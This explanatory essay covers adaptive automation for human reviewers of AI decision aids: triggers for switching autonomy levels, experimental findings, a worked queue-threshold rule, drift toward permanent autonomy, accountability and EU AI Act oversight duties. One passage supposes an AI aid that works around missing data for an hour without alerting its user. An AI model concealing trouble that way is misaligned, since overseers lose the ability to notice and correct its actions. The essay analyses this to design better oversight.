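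Most experiments on adaptive automation give the machine more to do when the person is busy, but the same signal can justify the opposite. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, describe a General Electric reactor whose control system can run normal operations by itself. If it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown, it returns those tasks to the operators. That makes sense for automation that engineers built for routine work. (Separate automatic systems handle the urgent safety actions.)

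### Events, workload, performance and predictions

| Signal | Typical measurement | When it arrives | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | An alarm, or a queue reaching a set length | As soon as a sensor or counter detects it | The same event overloads some people and not others |
| Workload | Brain activity, heart rate, pupil size | Once the person is under strain | Speech, emotion and brief fluctuations look like overload |
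| Performance | Missed targets, errors, slow responses | After performance has fallen | Careful work looks like slow work |
| Prediction | A model of the person or of incoming work | Before the overload, if the model is right | The person or the work differs from the model |

Defined events are the simplest signal to use because engineers only have to detect them and don't need a theory of the operator's mental state.

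Measuring a person's workload can improve the timing of automated help. O'Hara and Higgins report an experiment in which students did a tracking task while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Some got help when the recordings suggested their workload was rising. Others got help at times set by somebody else's recordings, or at random. Students whose own recordings triggered the help tracked better and reported less workload. Since everyone got help, the timing probably made the difference.

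Many other studies don't compare adaptive help with help that is always on. In one, people controlling four simulated drones did 50% better with help that depended on their physiological state than people who got no help, but help that was always on might have worked just as well.

The level of autonomy can also depend on the operator's performance, which can be measured without electrodes. In a 2009 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, students supervised several uncrewed vehicles, and automation turned on when they noticed too few changes on a map. These students noticed more changes and reported less workload than students who had the automation all the time. But this signal appears only after the operator has started missing changes, which is too late if one missed change would be a disaster.

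Speed is an especially risky measure of a reviewer's performance. Suppose checks take two minutes on average, and the aid stops waiting for approval when one takes longer than three. A reviewer who spends five minutes investigating something odd will lose authority over a case that needs human review. In Loft's aircraft-conflict experiment, people who rightly overruled the aid took longer than people making comparable decisions alone.

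An organisation could instead plant errors and measure the catch rate, as Anthropic did, but that takes time. A reviewer who sees two planted errors an hour needs five hours to produce ten results, and the surge may be over by then. Planted errors are better for setting the rule beforehand than for deciding when to apply it during a surge.

Predicting an overload could leave enough time to prevent it. Inagaki describes an experiment by Kaber and Riley that used declining performance on a secondary task as an early sign of trouble in the main one. Predicting overload for a reviewer with a queue may not require any psychological measurement. If 40 cases an hour are arriving and the reviewer can check 30, a manager can forecast the backlog an hour ahead.

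Even well-timed help can automate the wrong part of a task. When Kaber and colleagues used a secondary task to trigger automation in a simulated air traffic control job, participants did better with automation that gathered information or carried out actions than with automation that analysed the situation or made decisions. In another experiment, help that didn't match the demands of the task was much less effective and sometimes increased workload. Most AI decision aids analyse and recommend, so an overloaded reviewer may gain more from an aid that collects the relevant records than from one that recommends a decision.

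### Changes made by the person or by the machine

Letting people decide when to change the level of autonomy keeps them in charge, but, as Rouse argued, they may have no attention to spare when they most need help. The experiments Inagaki reviews had mixed results. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to hand over a tracking task. In others, leaving the choice to them worked less well when workload could jump suddenly, and tired people were less likely to hand over work even when they were supposed to.

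People don't always wait too long to turn to automation. *Understanding Is Key* (2018) describes research in which participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant switched to the automation once they could no longer manage by hand, even though it wasn't very reliable. Switching in time may be easier when the overload is obvious, as during a fault, than when a queue grows by one case every few minutes.

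O'Hara and Higgins also describe a study in which students supervised several autonomous vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they requested changes in the level of automation themselves than when their performance triggered the changes, but their workload was higher. In a simulation of moving a robot arm, the arrangement that worked best let the automation change its own level when performance fell and let the operator request or override a change.

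The machine can also offer to take over and let the person accept or refuse. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a flight simulator where participants had to hit ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles.

| Condition | Overall performance | Missed strikes | Workload out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
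| Autopilot that the pilot switches on | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI that offers to take over | 89% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

These results are encouraging but don't isolate the benefit of the offers. Participants flew the same basic mission six times, and in each round they flew with the AI last, after they had practiced more. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, whereas the autopilot only controlled height and heading. And a pilot in serious trouble may not have time to answer an offer.

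If the machine changes the level of autonomy without the person's approval, the person may not notice. In 1985, an engine failed on a Boeing 747 near San Francisco while the autopilot was flying. Inagaki recounts that the autopilot compensated by lowering the left wing, without alerting the pilots to how hard the aircraft had become to control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived about 32,000 feet before he regained control. An AI aid could hide trouble in a similar way if it worked around missing data for an hour without alerting the user and then handed over the case.

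One remedy is level 6.5, which *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) adds to the ten-step scale. At this level, the computer acts automatically as soon as it has told the person what it is going to do. At level 6 it first allows time for a veto, and at level 7 it informs the person only afterwards. Level 6.5 suits emergencies in which waiting would be dangerous but an unexplained action might lead the person to counteract it.

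An announcement may not be enough to win people's trust. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that could change its own level and take decisions when time was critical. Participants trusted it less after it made a mistake, and also after they disagreed with it and it was right. When it took safety actions they couldn't stop, their trust held up if the automation was completely reliable, but tended to fall if it was highly reliable but sometimes wrong.

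A machine's mistakes can also change how people respond to it. In driving experiments, Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*) found that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. People can lose trust even in an aid that is right, so an organisation that lets one take over during surges should expect complaints about correct decisions too. To tell which complaints are justified, it needs records of how the aid's decisions turned out.

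### What people lose while the machine is in charge

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 studies and found that more automation improved performance in routine conditions but made it worse when the automation failed. O'Hara and Higgins explain that "more" here means a higher level of autonomy, or automation of later functions such as choosing and carrying out actions. Beyond some point, the losses after a failure become severe, probably because people have stopped following the machine's work.

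Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that raising an aid's autonomy prevents 2 units of harm in each routine case but adds 100 whenever the aid fails and a person has to take over. The change is worthwhile if the aid fails in fewer than one case in 51. If surges bring unfamiliar cases that raise the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the same change does more harm than good.

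In one of the experiments O'Hara and Higgins describe, students managed a simulated environmental control system with an aid that failed to give any support in 10% of trials. At its lowest level of autonomy, the aid guided them in looking for faults. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and at the highest, it carried them out unless the student objected within 45 seconds. When the aid failed, students who were used to the two higher levels handled faults worse, partly because they had changed how they looked for information.

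In 2009, faulty airspeed sensors caused the autopilot of an Air France airliner to disconnect over the Atlantic. The aircraft crashed, killing 228 people. Investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings. The accident raised concerns about pilots losing their manual flying skills, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more practice at flying by hand, including when workload is low.

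Handing a task back to people from time to time can keep them alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had non-professionals track a target and manage fuel in a flight simulation. Automation monitored the engines throughout for some participants, while others periodically had to take over the monitoring. After a period of monitoring the engines themselves, participants were about 66% better at detecting that the automation had failed. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures, so the size of the benefit in professional work is uncertain.

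Kaber and Endsley (2003) changed the level of automation on a schedule while students tracked and eliminated targets. Low levels of automation gave the best performance on the main task, while intermediate levels gave students a better understanding of the situation. Changing the level mainly affected their workload and their performance on a secondary monitoring task. Scheduled changes can therefore free some attention, but they may not make up for a poorly chosen level.

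One failure doesn't keep people alert for long. In Inagaki and colleagues' cruise-control experiment, students took about twice as long to brake when an alert failed to appear. They became more watchful for a while, but their trust recovered quickly once the alerts worked again.

The best time to hand tasks back for practice is a quiet period, when people are neither in the middle of a surge in work nor exhausted from one. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve conflicts the automation had missed for each one-point rise in their workload above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely for a similar rise in fatigue.

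### A switching rule from start to finish

Suppose one reviewer checks an aid's recommendations in approval mode, taking two minutes on average. Normally 20 cases arrive an hour, but today there are 40. The recommendations lose most of their value after half an hour, so a case with 15 others ahead of it will probably be too late. The organisation has adopted this rule:

1. When the queue reaches 16 cases, counting the one under review, the aid starts carrying out new recommendations without approval if they are on a fixed list of low-harm actions.
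2. All other cases stay in approval mode.
3. A notice tells the reviewer and their manager what has changed, why, and when it will end.
4. Approval mode returns for all new cases when the queue falls to 5, or after two hours if that comes sooner. After an expiry, only the manager can restart the rule.

The organisation can draw up the list using the earlier comparison of harms. If an aid is right 95% of the time and a wrong action does 100 units of harm, a full check of its recommendation is worthwhile when the delay does less than 3.05 units. If a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm, that limit rises to 39.05. When the queue raises the harm from delay from 1 unit to 10, the aid should act alone in the first case but still wait for approval in the second.

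Suppose half of the new cases are on the list. Once the rule takes effect, only 20 cases an hour join the queue, and the reviewer can check 30. The queue takes an average of 66 minutes to fall from 16 to 5. In that time the aid acts alone on about 22 cases and gets about one of them wrong. If the surge continues, the queue then takes about another hour to climb back to 16.

The gap between 16 and 5 keeps the rule from switching on and off too frequently. If approval mode returned as soon as the queue fell to 15, the next arrival could switch it off again. With random arrivals and checks that vary in length as in the earlier queue formula, the mode would change about ten times an hour, compared with about once an hour with the wider gap. About half of the listed cases go unchecked during the surge under either version, so the wider gap makes the reviewer's job much more predictable with almost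 no loss of checks.

Frequent switching can harm performance. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. In another experiment, which O'Hara and Higgins describe, both switching an aid on and switching it off disrupted people playing the video game Tetris. They also cite a suggestion that automation should wait briefly before changing level, to make sure the new conditions will last.

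The notice needs to specify which cases the aid is now handling. Inagaki gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control when another vehicle cuts in ahead. The driver may assume the system has detected the new vehicle and will brake for it, when in fact the system is still following the old one. A reviewer who knows only that "surge mode is on" could similarly assume that the aid is handling a case that is waiting for approval.

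The rule doesn't work for every surge. If 70 cases arrive an hour and half are on the list, 35 an hour still need approval, which is more than the reviewer can check. The queue keeps growing, and the rule expires after two hours. The manager then has to find more reviewers, postpone cases, or restart the rule knowing it hasn't solved the problem. Adding actions to the list at that point would mean making the most important decision about autonomy when time pressure is worst.

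For decisions with their own deadlines, the rule could use the time remaining instead of queue length. The aid might take over a listed action when less time remains than the reviewer needs to check it. Control should again return to the reviewer only with some margin, when more time remains than the check needs, so that the case doesn't go back and forth if the deadline moves by a few seconds.

### How temporary authority becomes permanent

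An aid can keep its extra autonomy because the organisation adapts to having it. Suppose the manager sees a short queue and gives the reviewer other work for a third of each hour. The reviewer can now check only 20 cases an hour, so a normal day triggers the rule. Restoring approval mode would require hiring someone or taking the other work back.

The problems caused by restoring approval mode are also easier to see than those caused by letting the aid keep acting alone. When the manager restores it, the queue grows within the hour and people complain. The aid's mistakes may take weeks to surface, and nobody is checking the cases in which they would appear. Meanwhile, the reviewer gets less practice with the listed cases and becomes worse at catching mistakes in them.

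This outcome can be avoided. YouTube began relying more heavily on software in 2020, but within months it planned to bring back more human review, after successful appeals had exposed many of the mistakes. The expiry time helps because the increased autonomy ends unless someone decides to extend it. It works only if the manager can't renew it without thinking, so the organisation could require them to look at a random sample of the unchecked actions first.

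### Who answers for an unchecked decision

The reviewer can't fairly be held responsible for a listed action that the aid carried out without showing it to them. The people who wrote the list and chose the thresholds should be responsible for what the rule allowed, because they had time to think. The manager should be responsible for restarting the aid, and the reviewer for the checks they made. If the aid was much less accurate than its developer had claimed, the developer should be responsible for that.

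This division of responsibility depends on records that distinguish a person's approval from their silence. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for supervising uncrewed boats in which routine manoeuvres go ahead automatically and safety-critical actions are "human-approved". But the boats can also carry out a "human-approved" action when a visible countdown expires, which is veto mode. If the log recorded this as approval, an officer who was busy with another boat would look responsible for a decision they never made.

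The design by van Tuijn and colleagues also lets planners lock certain tasks before a mission so that nobody can switch them to autonomous operation during it. This prevents a hurried officer from giving away authority that the planners wanted a person to keep. The design is still a concept, developed with comments from only four naval experts.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices, but the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

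Article 14 requires human oversight to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. A rule like the one above could therefore comply if people can monitor the listed actions and reverse or stop them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

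Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a check. But an employer would struggle to argue that a reviewer given 100 cases an hour can oversee the system effectively, even with a stop button.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. An organisation planning a switching rule should check the amended Act for the dates in force.
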